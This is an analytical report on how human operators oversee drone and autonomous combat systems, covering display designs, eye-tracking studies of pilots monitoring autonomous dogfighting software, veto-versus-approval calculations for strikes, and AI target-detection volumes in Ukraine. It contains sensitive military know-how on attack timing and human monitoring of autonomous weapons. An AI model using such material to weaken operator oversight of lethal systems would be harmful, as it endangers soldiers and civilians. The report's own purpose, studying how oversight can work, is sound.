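Researchers call the narrow field of view in drone video the "soda straw" effect, because it is like looking through a drinking straw. Remedies they have tried include letting the operator turn the camera, surrounding the video with a computer-drawn landscape, and moving the viewpoint outside the drone.

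The largest measured improvement came from a movable camera. In *Effects of Visual Interaction Methods on Simulated Unmanned Aircraft Operator Situational Awareness*, Terwilliger (2012) randomly divided 150 volunteers aged 18 to 34 into five groups, who watched a simulated scene three screens wide and three screens high, scattered with coloured triangles, circles and squares. One group had a fixed view of the central screen. The others could look around using a joystick, head movements or one of two kinds of thumb switch. Following a method devised by Endsley, Terwilliger froze the scene five times and asked three questions at each stop, such as how many blue objects there were. People with the fixed view scored 54.6 percent on average, while the groups that could look around averaged 92 to 95 percent. Scores did not differ significantly among the four controls.

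Much of that gap comes from the test's design, because someone who can see only a ninth of a scene cannot count what is in the rest. Participants also weren't flying or attacking anything, so the experiment does not show how often a busy operator would look away from a target. Terwilliger warns that the joystick would be hard to use in flight, because the pilot may need both hands for the aircraft, and suggests a thumb switch on the throttle instead. For the patrol, a movable camera would help only if the operator thought to check the ditch. At close range, checking it would also mean losing sight of the vehicle.

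Surrounding the video with computer-drawn terrain gives the operator a wider view without turning the camera away. In *Comparing Situation Awareness for Two Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Human Interface Approaches*, Drury, Richer and colleagues (2006) set simulated drone video inside a larger landscape built from stored terrain data, with a silhouette of the drone in the middle. Twelve employees of a technology company searched for lost hunters in orange jackets with this display and with a plain video window. The drone flew itself, and the participants marked on a paper map each hunter they saw.

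Participants' marks were off by an average of 54 millimetres with the surround and 66 without it, a statistically significant difference. These averages count each missed hunter as an error of 125 millimetres. Participants missed about three hunters each with either display. The surround therefore helped them work out where a hunter was, but there was no clear sign that it helped them notice one. Two of the twelve participants accounted for more than half of the net improvement in accuracy, and four did worse with the surround. Participants still strongly preferred it, although one found the extra terrain "distracting at first".

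Stored terrain could show the operator the ditch, but not the soldiers lying in it. Showing the soldiers takes live information, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory added by drawing symbols directly over the video. *Simulation assessment of synthetic vision system concepts for UAV operations* (Calhoun, Draper and colleagues, 2006) describes a simulation in which participants turned and zoomed a camera to find and mark targets. The results indicated that the symbols could improve situation awareness, reduce workload and shorten the time to mark a target. *'Picture-in-Picture' Augmentation of UAV Workstation Video Display* (Ruff, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2007) then tested symbols together with a synthetic surround. The surround cut the average time to mark a landmark by 60 percent and made errors in the alignment of the symbols less harmful.

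An overlay of this kind could put the patrol's blue symbol on the video, or at its edge, where the operator is already looking. But a patrol moves, unlike a landmark, so its reported position may be wrong. When the frame is 80 metres wide, an error of 10 metres shifts the symbol by 160 pixels, an eighth of the picture. An operator might look at the marked spot, see an empty stretch of ditch and decide that the symbol was wrong. The overlay also has the same gaps as the data behind it, so a civilian who isn't on the map won't have a symbol on the video either.

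### Switching between drones

An operator in charge of several drones has to start afresh with each new camera view. Lefebvre and colleagues were concerned that people would carry over what they had learned from the previous view. Someone who knows that friendly forces are south of the first target might assume they are also south of the second. Their remedy was a 6.5-second animation in which the view pulls back from the first scene, cuts to a high view of the next area and descends to the new camera's position.

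Lefebvre and colleagues tested the animation on 13 people, each supervising four simulated drones. After a switch, participants had to find and mark enemy tanks and later answer a question about the scene. They rated their situation awareness higher with the animation, and 11 of the 13 thought it helped them find the tanks. Their answers to the question were no better, as they made five errors with the animation and four without it. The animation made their first camera movement about 12 degrees more accurate and did not harm performance on side tasks such as responding to radio calls.

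With the animation, however, participants took 28.7 seconds to mark the first tank, against 22.6 seconds without it. The researchers attributed the delay to the zoom, because people without the animation used the 6.5 seconds to zoom out while the others had to wait to regain control. When timed from the moment the camera was fully zoomed out, the animation group was 2.3 seconds faster, but the difference was not significant. This correction is fair for judging whether the animation helps people understand a scene. In an attack, the uncorrected time matters more, because the operator has lost control of the camera and several seconds in which to decide.

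When designers test these displays, an operator's report of feeling well informed is weak evidence that the operator knows where the patrol is, because the ratings did not match the answers.

### Looking from outside the drone

For *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Control in a Digital Twin*, Vona, Amer and colleagues (2025) built a virtual copy of their laboratory and kept it synchronized with a small DJI drone flying in the real room. Nineteen participants, wearing headsets that showed the copy, steered the drone through courses of nine rings. They viewed the copy from the drone's own position, from two positions behind and above it, and from a fixed point in the corner.

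Flights were slowest in the first-person view, averaging 143 seconds, against 76 seconds in the third-person view from slightly behind and above the drone. Participants also reported more mental demand and effort in first person. Their total deviation from the ideal path was nearly twice as large, but this measure adds up errors along the way and so penalizes long flights. The difference was much less clear after adjustment for path length. First-person flying was smoother, perhaps because participants were being careful. Ratings of situation awareness did not differ significantly between the views.

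Six people named the first-person view as their favourite and nine as their least favourite. Nobody ranked third person last. Vona and colleagues recommend the third-person view as the default in cluttered places, with first person as an option.

A drone over a battlefield could not easily offer the same choice. The laboratory had a complete model of the room and a tracking system accurate to less than a millimetre. A battlefield model would be out of date as soon as a vehicle moved or a wall fell, and the view from behind the drone would omit a patrol that was missing from the model. The experiment is good evidence that first-person flying is demanding and leaves operators less attention for a map, but its participants did not have to identify targets or protect bystanders.

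### Camera and map in attack decisions

No published experiment appears to have had drone operators decide whether to attack using the forward camera alone, the tactical picture alone, or both. The closest evidence comes from Canadian military studies of infantry soldiers. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), participants saw a simulated landscape from a soldier's viewpoint. As figures appeared, they had to shoot the enemies and spare the friends.

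Twenty-four people did this in three conditions: without help, with a device on the rifle that lit up when they aimed at a friend, and with a hand-held map of friendly positions. The two aids worked about equally well, reducing mistaken attacks on friends and slightly raising the already high share of enemies that people shot. Since someone who fires at everything also hits every enemy, Bryant and Smith separately measured how well people told friends from enemies and how ready they were to shoot. Both aids made people better at telling friends from enemies, but people with the map leaned towards shooting, whereas those with the rifle device or no help leaned towards holding fire.

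A likely explanation is that people treated any figure without a friendly symbol as an enemy. That works while the map is complete and current. In a second experiment with 24 people, the researchers made the map lag ten seconds behind the soldiers' movements. Participants still shot nearly as many enemies but attacked significantly more friends. Those who were warned about the delay still could not compensate for it, which is troubling for any display that relies on a notice such as "positions may be out of date".

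*Impact of civilians on the effectiveness of blue force tracking* (Bryant, 2013), a later study from the same laboratory, added civilians. It found that a real-time map of friendly positions still greatly improved decisions, but by less than in the earlier work. A ten-second lag in the map again led to more mistaken attacks on friends, but it made no difference to attacks on civilians, presumably because the map never showed them.

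These results apply only partly to drones. Participants looked at a figure ahead of them and then checked a separate map, much as a drone operator might watch video and then check a tactical picture, but their task was to identify the figure they were aiming at. In the patrol case, the operator may have identified the vehicle correctly, and the danger is to people outside the frame. An operator who uses the map only to check the target could perform well in these experiments and still kill the patrol.

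*Blue force tracking for dismounted soldiers* (Ho, Tombu and colleagues, 2019) came closer to that situation. Participants led a simulated group of soldiers supporting an attack, and an event could occur that affected whether they should go ahead. Some had no tracking, some had a map of friendly positions, and others saw those positions drawn over their view of the scene. Tracking helped people detect the event, and accurate tracking sped up some of their decisions to attack but did not make them more accurate. In a separate experiment with 36 people, an inaccurate map did no measurable harm, unlike the delayed map in Bryant and Smith's study. The tasks may explain the difference, since a leader looking for a friendly unit can tolerate an error that would matter a great deal to someone about to shoot a particular figure.

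Drawing positions over the scene brought no more benefit than the hand-held map, so an overlay on drone video may not solve the patrol's problem. The Air Force experiments found that overlays sped up the search for targets, but Ho and colleagues tested what people decided once they had the information, and neither display made a difference to those decisions.

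## Where do operators look while a machine fights?

A map of friendly positions can help an operator only if the operator looks at it and takes it in. Researchers use eye trackers to study where operators look. These devices film a person's eyes and estimate which point the person is looking at, either on a screen or in the scene outside.

Eyes do not sweep smoothly across a display. They stop for a fraction of a second, jump and stop again. A stop is a fixation and a jump is a saccade, and people take in detail mainly during fixations. Dwell time is the total time the eyes spend in one area, such as the map. Researchers also count switches between areas, and some calculate how evenly a person spreads their looking. A common measure of this is entropy,

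H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of looking that goes to area i. For an operator with only a video and a map, an even split gives 1, looking only at the video gives 0, and 90 percent video with 10 percent map gives about 0.47. A higher score is not necessarily better, since the right split depends on what is happening on each display.

Eye fixations are short enough for an operator to check a map even in a fast attack. In *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), military students directing a simulated convoy escort had fixations that typically lasted between 0.2 and 0.35 seconds, depending on the part of the display. An operator could make roughly 15 to 25 fixations of that length in the five seconds when the patrol is outside the 30° lens's view. Looking at the map and back would take only as long as a few fixations, though understanding the map may take longer.

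### Why looking is not the same as knowing

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), a US Army study, used an eye tracker accurate to between half a degree and one degree. One degree is about a centimetre on a screen 60 centimetres away. That is accurate enough to tell whether an operator looked at the map, but perhaps not whether they looked at the patrol's blue symbol or the vehicle's red one beside it.

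People can also notice things without looking straight at them. In an experiment reported in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), soldiers watched for civilians appearing in windows. They reported 98 percent of the civilians they had glanced at and 72 percent of those they had not. An analyst with only the eye-tracking record would have wrongly concluded that the soldiers were unaware of most of the civilians they hadn't glanced at.

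The opposite mistake is more dangerous for the patrol. Jei and colleagues describe inattentional blindness, in which a person misses something visible because their attention is elsewhere, and change blindness, in which a person misses a change that happens during a brief interruption to their view. An operator wondering whether the vehicle is hostile might look directly at the blue symbol and not notice it. An operator who looks from the map to the video for a few seconds and back may not notice that the symbol has moved.

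Researchers also disagree about what a long look means. Vogl and colleagues treated time spent watching an automated task as a sign of distrust, reasoning that people who trust a machine leave it alone. Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues hypothesized in *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms* (2024) that people who trust a system look longer at the critical parts of its display. Both ideas are plausible, so an operator staring at the software's box round the vehicle could be showing either distrust or trust. Eye tracking is much more informative when the experiment also tests what the person knew or did.

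### Supervised dogfights

The closest thing to watching a machine fight in real conditions comes from Air Combat Evolution, a programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency. DARPA's *ACE* says that a person may set the strategy, rank the targets and choose the weapon, while the machine handles the details of manoeuvre and tactics. The pilot sits in the aircraft that the machine flies. The programme used dogfights as its test problem and aimed both to increase pilots' trust in the machine and to match that trust to how well the machine performs. These aims conflict when a pilot already trusts the machine too much.

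*Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), a briefing by a US Air Force colonel, describes a method in which the pilot does a mission commander's task during a semi-automated dogfight. An eye tracker on the helmet helps measure how the pilot divides attention between the task and the dogfight. Pilots who trust the machine should have more attention to spare for the mission. An earlier contest gave some reason to trust it with the flying, as an AI agent beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course five fights to nil. Javorsek attributes the win to superior aiming and decision making.

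Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) used this method in live flight in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*. Their experiment had nine pilots and nine scenarios. In each scenario, pilots worked on a mission-management task while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked, their workload and their performance on the mission task. They identified three possible signs of trust that a computer could calculate during the flight: whether the pilot switched the autonomy off, the pilot's workload, and the "cross-check ratio". They checked these against traditional trust questionnaires.

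A cross-check is a pilot's habit of moving the eyes regularly among the instruments and the view outside. The cross-check ratio extends the idea to the machine, by relating the attention a pilot spends checking the autonomy to the attention spent on other work. A simple version would be

C = t_check / (t_check + t_task)

where t_check is the time spent watching how the machine is flying and t_task is the time spent on the mission task. A pilot who watched the fight for 15 seconds in a minute and worked on the mission for the other 45 would have a ratio of 0.25. But one stare of 15 seconds and fifteen glances of one second would produce the same ratio. The first pilot would leave the machine unwatched for up to 45 seconds at a stretch, while the second might never leave it for more than a few. A ratio based on the number of glances would separate the two pilots but would miss how long each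 glance lasted.

In a close dogfight, a pilot gets much of the evidence about how the machine is doing by looking outside, at the opponent and the ground, to judge whether the aircraft is winning or about to crash. A pilot who keeps looking out is therefore not necessarily distracted, and the right balance between looking outside and doing the mission task changes during the fight. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022) examines how workload varies with factors such as the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions. It is a thesis from the University of Iowa, where Highland and Schnell worked and which also took part in the Skunk Works test. A pilot who checked the machine equally often throughout a fight would probably check too often when the opponent was far away and not often enough when it was close.

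Highland and colleagues acknowledge that future work has to sort the trust they measured into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. Their experiment supports the claim that researchers can measure a pilot's monitoring in real flight, but it does not establish how much monitoring is enough.

An FPV operator's displays are arranged the other way round, with the video showing how the drone is flying and the map showing the wider situation. An operator with a low cross-check ratio, who rarely looks at the video, could be neglecting the drone or doing exactly what the patrol needs.

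### Attention guidance and higher trust

Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested an "attention calibration system" meant to improve how pilots divide their attention. Pilots did combat-related tasks other than flying, with and without the system, while their aircraft went through real air-combat manoeuvres. With the system, they did better at their tasks, reported or showed more trust in the autonomy and had a lower workload. The abstract doesn't give the number of pilots or the size of any effect, so the improvement could be large or barely noticeable in practice.

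The better performance was on tasks other than flying. This helps a pilot who has a mission to run, but it isn't evidence that the pilots became better at catching the machine's mistakes. The experimenters also only simulated the autonomous agents' control of the aircraft, so the pilots experienced real manoeuvres but were trusting a machine that was not actually flying.

Whether the extra trust was warranted depends on how reliable the machine was compared with the pilot. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022), a presentation on dogfighting software, uses a definition with three probabilities: the machine's actual chance of success (P_auto), the pilot's chance of success by hand (P_man), and the pilot's estimate of the machine's chance (P_trust).

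- Overtrust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto
- Undertrust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto

Suppose a pilot would succeed 60 percent of the time by hand, and a new display raises the pilot's estimate of the machine's success rate from 50 to 70 percent. The display has corrected undertrust if the machine actually succeeds 80 percent of the time, but created overtrust if it succeeds only 40 percent of the time. A questionnaire would record the same rise in both cases. Smith and Schnell's result would be much more persuasive if they had tested whether the pilots' trust fell when the autonomy flew badly.

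The definition also does not count a pilot as overtrusting the same 80 percent machine if the pilot believes it succeeds 99 percent of the time, because letting the machine fly is still the better choice. That pilot may still stop checking for the one failure in five. A weapon's operator needs to know when to watch the machine as well as when to let it take over.

Taylor describes a helmet display, tested in virtual reality, that would give pilots some of this information. It showed the autonomy's assessment of the aircraft's position (offensive, neutral or defensive), the estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and a warning of coming hard manoeuvres. Pilots found the position indicator useful, although some wanted it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to compute and would be useful only if it were reliable. The manoeuvre warning was not fully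 working during the evaluation. The autonomy revised its assessments several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display enough for people to follow it. Taylor notes that calibrating people's trust in a system well must sometimes mean lowering it, which is awkward for a programme meant to increase trust.

Later in DARPA's programme, AI flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. Niles reports in *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* that the safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but never had to take over. This is an encouraging result for the software, but it gives little idea of how quickly a pilot busy with another task would have noticed a serious failure.

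### Keeping track of several drones

A person directing several drones has to remember where each one is. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, tested this with five professional military helicopter pilots in an attack-helicopter simulator. The pilots used touchscreens to send drones to waypoints or order simulated attacks, starting with one drone and working up to seven. They did not have to fly the helicopter at the same time. Occasionally, they received an instruction on one screen to look at a particular drone on the map. Shillig and colleagues replayed the recordings at a tenth of normal speed and timed how long the pilot's eyes took to find the drone.

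| Drones under control | Timed looks | Median time to find the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 s |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 s |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 s |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 s |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 s |

Shillig and colleagues concluded that pilots could keep track of significantly fewer than the five to seven objects they had expected, because looks were slower with three drones than with two. The data are too weak to support this conclusion. None of the differences was statistically significant, and pilots with four drones were almost as quick as pilots with two. The number of drones also rose during the session, so practice and workload changed together. Some of the slowest looks came with only two drones, which the researchers attribute to too little training beforehand.

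Pilots who knew where a drone was looked almost straight to it. Pilots who were less sure often looked first at another drone, frequently one they had just been using, and then corrected the mistake. In one recording, a pilot asked to find the drone called White looked near two targets and a waypoint before finding it, all in half a second. An operator hurrying to find a friendly patrol on a crowded map could make the same mistake. A half-second delay is acceptable in most attacks, provided the operator notices that the first symbol was the wrong one. But the experiment only tested how pilots found drones they controlled themselves, and a patrol the operator had never dealt with could be harder to find.

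### Target boxes and attentional tunnelling

Attentional tunnelling means staying fixed on one source of information while missing important facts elsewhere. An operator who looks at the video for a long time shows it only if they also miss something important that they had a chance to notice.

Software that draws a box round a target could make this more likely. A bright box attracts the eye, which is its purpose, but it attracts the eye away from everything without a box. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* cites research in medicine, where computer-drawn marks on images have drawn specialists away from unmarked problems or led them to stop searching too soon, especially when problems were rare. The same could happen to an operator who sees a box round the vehicle and feels that the search is over. (Accepting the box's label without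 checking it is automation bias, which is a separate error.)

The 2022 experiment tested boxes with 40 male soldiers in virtual reality. Each participant guarded a checkpoint while a figure in camouflage walked towards it. The participant had to shoot the figure or let it pass, depending on the camouflage pattern, and at the same time report any civilian who appeared in one of four nearby windows. About ten civilians were usually in view. In one block of trials the software drew a yellow box round the approaching figure, in another it surrounded the figure with a soft glow, and in a third it added nothing. The software also wrongly marked three or four civilians at any moment.

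The boxes did not help participants spot the approaching soldier sooner, and participants made about as many mistakes in telling friend from enemy with them as without. With the boxes, they also let the soldier come slightly closer before deciding, to 25 metres on average, compared with 27.7 metres without any marking. The boxes did not show which side the soldier was on, so they could not have helped directly with identification. Across all conditions, participants misidentified 31 percent of friendly soldiers and 15 percent of enemies. Some camouflage patterns were an almost even mixture of the two sides' designs, which made errors inevitable, but participants tended to err towards shooting.

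The boxes did not cause measurable tunnelling either. Participants spent 55 percent of their looking time on the approaching soldier and 21 percent on the windows, and they reported 87.5 percent of the civilians who appeared in the windows, taking 1.33 seconds on average. To make the test harder, half of these civilians appeared only while the participant was looking at the soldier. With the soft glow, participants reported 81 percent of those civilians, compared with 90 percent of those who appeared on a timer. This difference could be a sign of tunnelling, but several participants said the glow was uncomfortable to look at, and they spent more time looking at the general surroundings when it was on, which would be unexpected if they were tunnelling.

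This result is reassuring only for situations like the one in the experiment. Participants knew that a civilian might appear, saw one on most trials and had only four windows to check. The civilian was never more than 31 degrees from the centre of the scene and kept moving slightly, which makes a person easier to spot from the corner of the eye. The researchers acknowledge that these conditions may have turned an unexpected event into a routine second task.

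The patrol is a much harder case. The operator may go through dozens of attacks with no friendly patrol nearby, and so has little reason to expect one. The soldiers are lying still, and once they leave the frame the only sign of them is a small map symbol that may not move or flash. Tunnelling is a reasonable worry under these conditions, but the experiment neither confirms it nor rules it out for drone operators.

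### Displays that respond to the eyes

A display could track the operator's eyes and draw attention to the map only when the operator has missed something there. Jei and colleagues tested a system of this kind with 25 people, mostly cadets and other students with military ties. Each participant commanded a simulated mission to protect a convoy in hostile territory, using three 70-inch screens and a tabletop display. Three drones, run by simulated operators, searched for missiles, and the participant could hold the convoy, change its route or move the drones. The system displayed a warning message, changed a colour or flashed a red box only when the participant did not look at the relevant area within three seconds of an important event.

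Every participant did one session with the system and one without. Jei and colleagues scored each session out of 100 according to the convoy's condition, the time taken and the late air strikes reported. Overall, scores were significantly better with the system, but only participants who did the session without it first improved. Those who started with the system scored about the same in both sessions.

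Practice could explain this pattern. Suppose the system raises a person's score by a points and practice raises it by b. People who used the system second would improve by a + b between sessions. People who used it first would gain b from practice but lose a when the system was removed, so their score would change by b − a, which is close to zero if the two effects are about equal. If this explanation is right, the system helped everyone. It may instead have helped only people who already knew the task, which matters for deciding whom to give it to. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, and Jei and colleagues recommend another in which different people use each version.

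Participants did not make decisions significantly faster with the system. After an interruption, their median time to a first complex decision was 7 seconds with it and 11 without, but individual times varied too much for the difference to be reliable. For simple decisions, the medians were 5 seconds with it and 4 without. Participants spent less time looking at the convoy's health bar with the system, and Jei and colleagues suggest that they needed to check it less because the convoy was doing better. This was one of 16 comparisons of eye movements, most of which showed no significant difference, and it would no longer be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

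After the experiment, 88 percent of participants said they had not noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues take this as evidence that the system was unobtrusive, and suggest that people may have used the information without being aware of it. A few participants remembered the messages and said they had acted on them. A cue that works without being noticed may be ideal for a convoy mission lasting many minutes, but in a drone attack, an operator who doesn't consciously notice a warning about the patrol is unlikely to call off the attack because of it.

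The three-second wait would also have to be shorter. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 90 metres in three seconds. If the patrol started walking towards the vehicle five seconds before impact, the warning would appear with two seconds left. A shorter wait would produce more unnecessary warnings, since an operator might have been about to look anyway. The cue also has to appear where the operator can see it, which for an operator in goggles is on the video. Jei and colleagues are testing sound cues for people who are looking away from the main screen. They also had to discard two of the 25 sessions with the system because they could not calibrate the eye tracker for those participants, so a weapon's display would need to work safely without eye tracking.

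### Explanations and handovers of control

Vogl and colleagues asked whether people stay better informed when a machine explains itself, and when they decide for themselves to hand over control. The 24 participants were qualified Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flying hours. At a desktop computer, they simultaneously responded to warning lights, tuned radios, kept a moving circle on a target and balanced fuel between tanks. Software could take over a task when it estimated that the workload was too high, and it performed the task about as well as a novice or slightly better.

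A panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would act was visible in some sessions and hidden in others. The software either suggested a handover and left the aviator to decide, or took and returned tasks automatically. Each aviator spent ten minutes with each combination. The researchers froze the screen at intervals and asked questions about all three of Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The table gives average scores between 0 and 1, with higher scores better.

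| | Panel hidden, forced handover | Panel hidden, voluntary handover | Panel shown, forced handover | Panel shown, voluntary handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Voluntary handovers clearly improved comprehension. Part of the reason may be that one question asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which people would remember better if they had made that choice themselves. Voluntary handovers were also associated with significantly worse perception of basic facts, such as which lights were on, perhaps because deciding about each handover distracted people.

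The effect of the panel is much less clear. Vogl and colleagues conclude that it increased workload and that aviators predicted events better without it, and they recommend hiding such explanations by default. But in their table of averages, scores for predicting events are much higher with the panel. The two individual workload measures that differed significantly, multitasking efficiency and performance on the warning lights, also have better averages with the panel. The aviators' own ratings of their workload hardly changed. Unless the table contains an error, it contradicts the recommendation, so this study does not justify removing explanations from a weapon's display.

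Vogl and colleagues also report that voluntary handovers improved trust. When the software took over the fuel task automatically, aviators spent more of their time watching it than when they had chosen to hand it over. This was the only measure of trust on which the handover method alone had a significant effect, and there was no such effect on the trust questionnaires. Since the software's target score on the fuel task was only 80 percent, the extra watching could equally have reflected prudence rather than distrust.

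The difference between the two kinds of handover still matters in terminal guidance. An operator who orders a drone to lock on knows that the machine has taken over the steering. If the drone takes over by itself when jamming breaks the link, the operator has to notice the change and work out whether an abort command can still get through.

### How far the experiments apply to a drone attack

The experiments differ in whether the participants were really flying, whether weapons were involved and what the participants were able to miss.

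| Study | Setting | Weapons | What a participant could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highland and colleagues | Real flight | Mock air combat | Poor flying by the autonomy |
| Smith and Schnell | Real flight, simulated autonomy | Mock air combat | Poor flying by the supposed autonomy |
| Shillig and colleagues | Helicopter simulator | Simulated attacks | The position of their own drones |
| *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* | Virtual reality | Simulated shooting | A civilian in a window |
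| Jei and colleagues | Simulated command centre | Simulated air strikes | A lost drone or a threat to the convoy |
| Vogl and colleagues | Desktop computer | None | A light, a radio call or a fuel problem |

The flight experiments are the best evidence that a person can do useful work while a machine manoeuvres in combat, because the pilots faced acceleration, noise and physical danger. They are weaker evidence about decisions to attack, since the pilots were in mock fights against known opponents. The virtual-reality experiment comes closest to such a decision. Its participants could shoot the wrong person, but they knew nobody would die. Vogl and colleagues' study had no targets, so its results are about how people keep track of what a machine is doing and are only indirect evidence of whether they would notice a patrol.

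The pilots in the dogfights had a strong reason to keep checking the machine, because they were aboard and a mistake could have killed them. A drone operator may be several kilometres from the target, and failing to check the map endangers the patrol instead of the operator.

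## How much can an operator decide in the time available?

An operator can check the map for the patrol only if the decision window is long enough. Its length depends on how far away the target is, how fast the drone is closing on it, and how long pictures and orders take to travel.

### Calculating the decision window

The window in seconds is

W = D/v − t_video − t_command − t_abort

where D is the distance at which the camera first shows the target usefully and v is the closing speed. The operator loses t_video waiting for the picture to arrive and t_command while an order travels back to the drone. The last term, t_abort, covers the end of the flight, when the drone is too close to turn away or disarm itself.

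Closing speed is the rate at which the gap between a drone and its target shrinks, and it can be very different from the drone's own speed. Lange (2026), in *The Three Developments Pushing Autonomy in UAVs*, gives the example of an interceptor flying at 300 km/h towards a Shahed cruising at 185 km/h. Head-on, they approach each other at 485 km/h, so the interceptor closes a two-kilometre gap in about 15 seconds. If it chased the Shahed from behind, the gap would shrink at only 115 km/h, and closing it would take about 63 seconds.

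The table below assumes a video delay of 0.3 seconds, a command delay of 0.2 seconds and an abort limit of 1.5 seconds, or two seconds in all. It also assumes that checking the map takes eight seconds: one to find the right place, three to match the symbols to the video, and four to decide and press a button. All these figures are illustrative, but the times for finding the place and for deciding have some support. The helicopter pilots tested by Shillig and colleagues usually found their own drones on a map in less than a second, and the median time for simple decisions in the convoy experiment by Jei and colleagues was four or five seconds.

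| Situation | Time to impact | Window after delays | Left after checking the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drone closing at 108 km/h from 1 km | 33.3 s | 31.3 s | 23.3 s |
| Closing at 300 km/h from 2 km | 24.0 s | 22.0 s | 14.0 s |
| Closing at 500 km/h from 2 km | 14.4 s | 12.4 s | 4.4 s |
| Closing at 500 km/h from 1 km | 7.2 s | 5.2 s | 2.8 s too few |

At 300 km/h, the operator has time to check the map and take another look. At 500 km/h, there is time for little more than one check. If haze or darkness hides the target until it is one kilometre away, the drone hits before the operator has finished checking.

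The slow attack drone gives the operator much longer to judge some facts than others, because they become visible at different distances. The operator may recognize the vehicle from a kilometre away and have 31 seconds to think about it. But the 30° lens barely shows a raised arm until about eight seconds before impact, which leaves six seconds after delays. If the patrol gets up and walks towards the vehicle five seconds before impact, a map that is ten seconds behind will show the movement only after the explosion.

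### Approval and veto when time runs out

Cummings and Guerlain's *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* uses a ten-level scale of automation. At level 5 (human in the loop), the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6 (human on the loop), it acts unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. If the operator doesn't decide in time, the target escapes at level 5 and is attacked at level 6.

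Operators of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile, had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution during the Iraq war, according to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. An eight-second check of the map would have used most of that time.

Suppose the software selects the wrong target in a share e of attacks. The operator notices an error with probability d, and once the operator has noticed it, a stop order arrives in time with probability c. The share of attacks that go ahead against a wrong target is then

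e(1 − cd)

If e is 2 percent, c is 0.7 and d is 0.5, the result is 1.3 percent. In 1,000 attacks, the software would select 20 wrong targets. The operator would notice ten of them and stop seven of those in time, and the other 13 attacks would go ahead. The veto would prevent only about a third of the errors.

In this example, noticing more errors would help more than improving the link. If the operator noticed 90 percent of errors, about seven wrong attacks would remain, compared with ten if every stop order arrived in time. In practice the two probabilities are connected, because an operator who notices a mistake late is less likely to stop the attack.

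With approval, c drops out of the calculation, because withholding an order doesn't require a signal to reach the drone. An operator who is equally good at noticing errors and has time to check every target would let through errors at a rate of e(1 − d), or 1 percent, which is only slightly better than the veto. The difference grows when the operator can't check everything, because the drone attacks unchecked targets under a veto but leaves them alone under approval, whether they are the right targets or the wrong ones.

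A link failure, such as one caused by jamming, can take the operator out of the loop. Lange describes interceptors that lock on when their software's confidence in a target is high enough. The pilot can then start the final approach, but if the connection fails, the interceptor starts it automatically, even if the pilot is still undecided. Anyone assessing such a weapon needs to know what it does by default both with and without a working link.

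### Targets that arrive faster than reviews

If a new target arrives every five seconds and each review takes eight, one operator can review at most 5/8 of the targets, or 62.5 percent. The operator could reach that share only by working without a pause and immediately skipping any target there was no time to review.

An operator who takes the targets in order of arrival will do worse, because each one waits three seconds longer than the one before. At a closing speed of 300 km/h from two kilometres, a target can wait up to 14 seconds and still be reviewed in time. The first five targets meet that limit, but the sixth waits 15 seconds. At 500 km/h, the operator is too late for the third. From then on, every review would finish too late, unless the display removed targets that could no longer be reviewed in time.

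A second operator would raise capacity to 125 percent of the arrival rate, which is enough if the targets are evenly spaced. In real attacks, targets often arrive in bunches, so planners need to know how many arrive in the busiest minute as well as in an average one.

An average detection rate can hide peaks too fast for one operator to review. Avengers, part of the DELTA software that gives Ukrainian forces a shared map of the battlefield, searches video from drones and fixed cameras for military vehicles. It automatically detects 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, a figure Ukrainska Pravda (2024) reported that September. That averages one every 50 seconds, and reviewing them at eight seconds each would take less than 27 hours of work a week. But if a tenth of the week's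 detections came in a single hour, one would arrive every three seconds, and at least three people would have to work without a break to review them.

The Cipher Brief cites the 12,000 figure when it asks at what point human validation of targets becomes a fiction. The figure is a count of detections, not decisions to attack, so it can't be used to answer that question. The ministry does not specify how many people review the detections or whether the same vehicle can be counted twice.

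More recent figures suggest a much larger flow of video. In August 2026, according to Janes, the ministry reported that a detection system trained on the Avengers Labs platform was processing more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detecting 70 percent of all targets in real time. Digital State reports that Avengers can classify a vehicle in as little as two seconds. At that rate, even one stream could produce four candidates during an eight-second review. The 70 percent figure also means the software misses three targets in ten, and an operator who checks only what it detects will miss them too.

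This matters for weapons as well as intelligence. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* reports that models trained on Avengers data support terminal guidance and can let a drone search a defined area for targets by itself.

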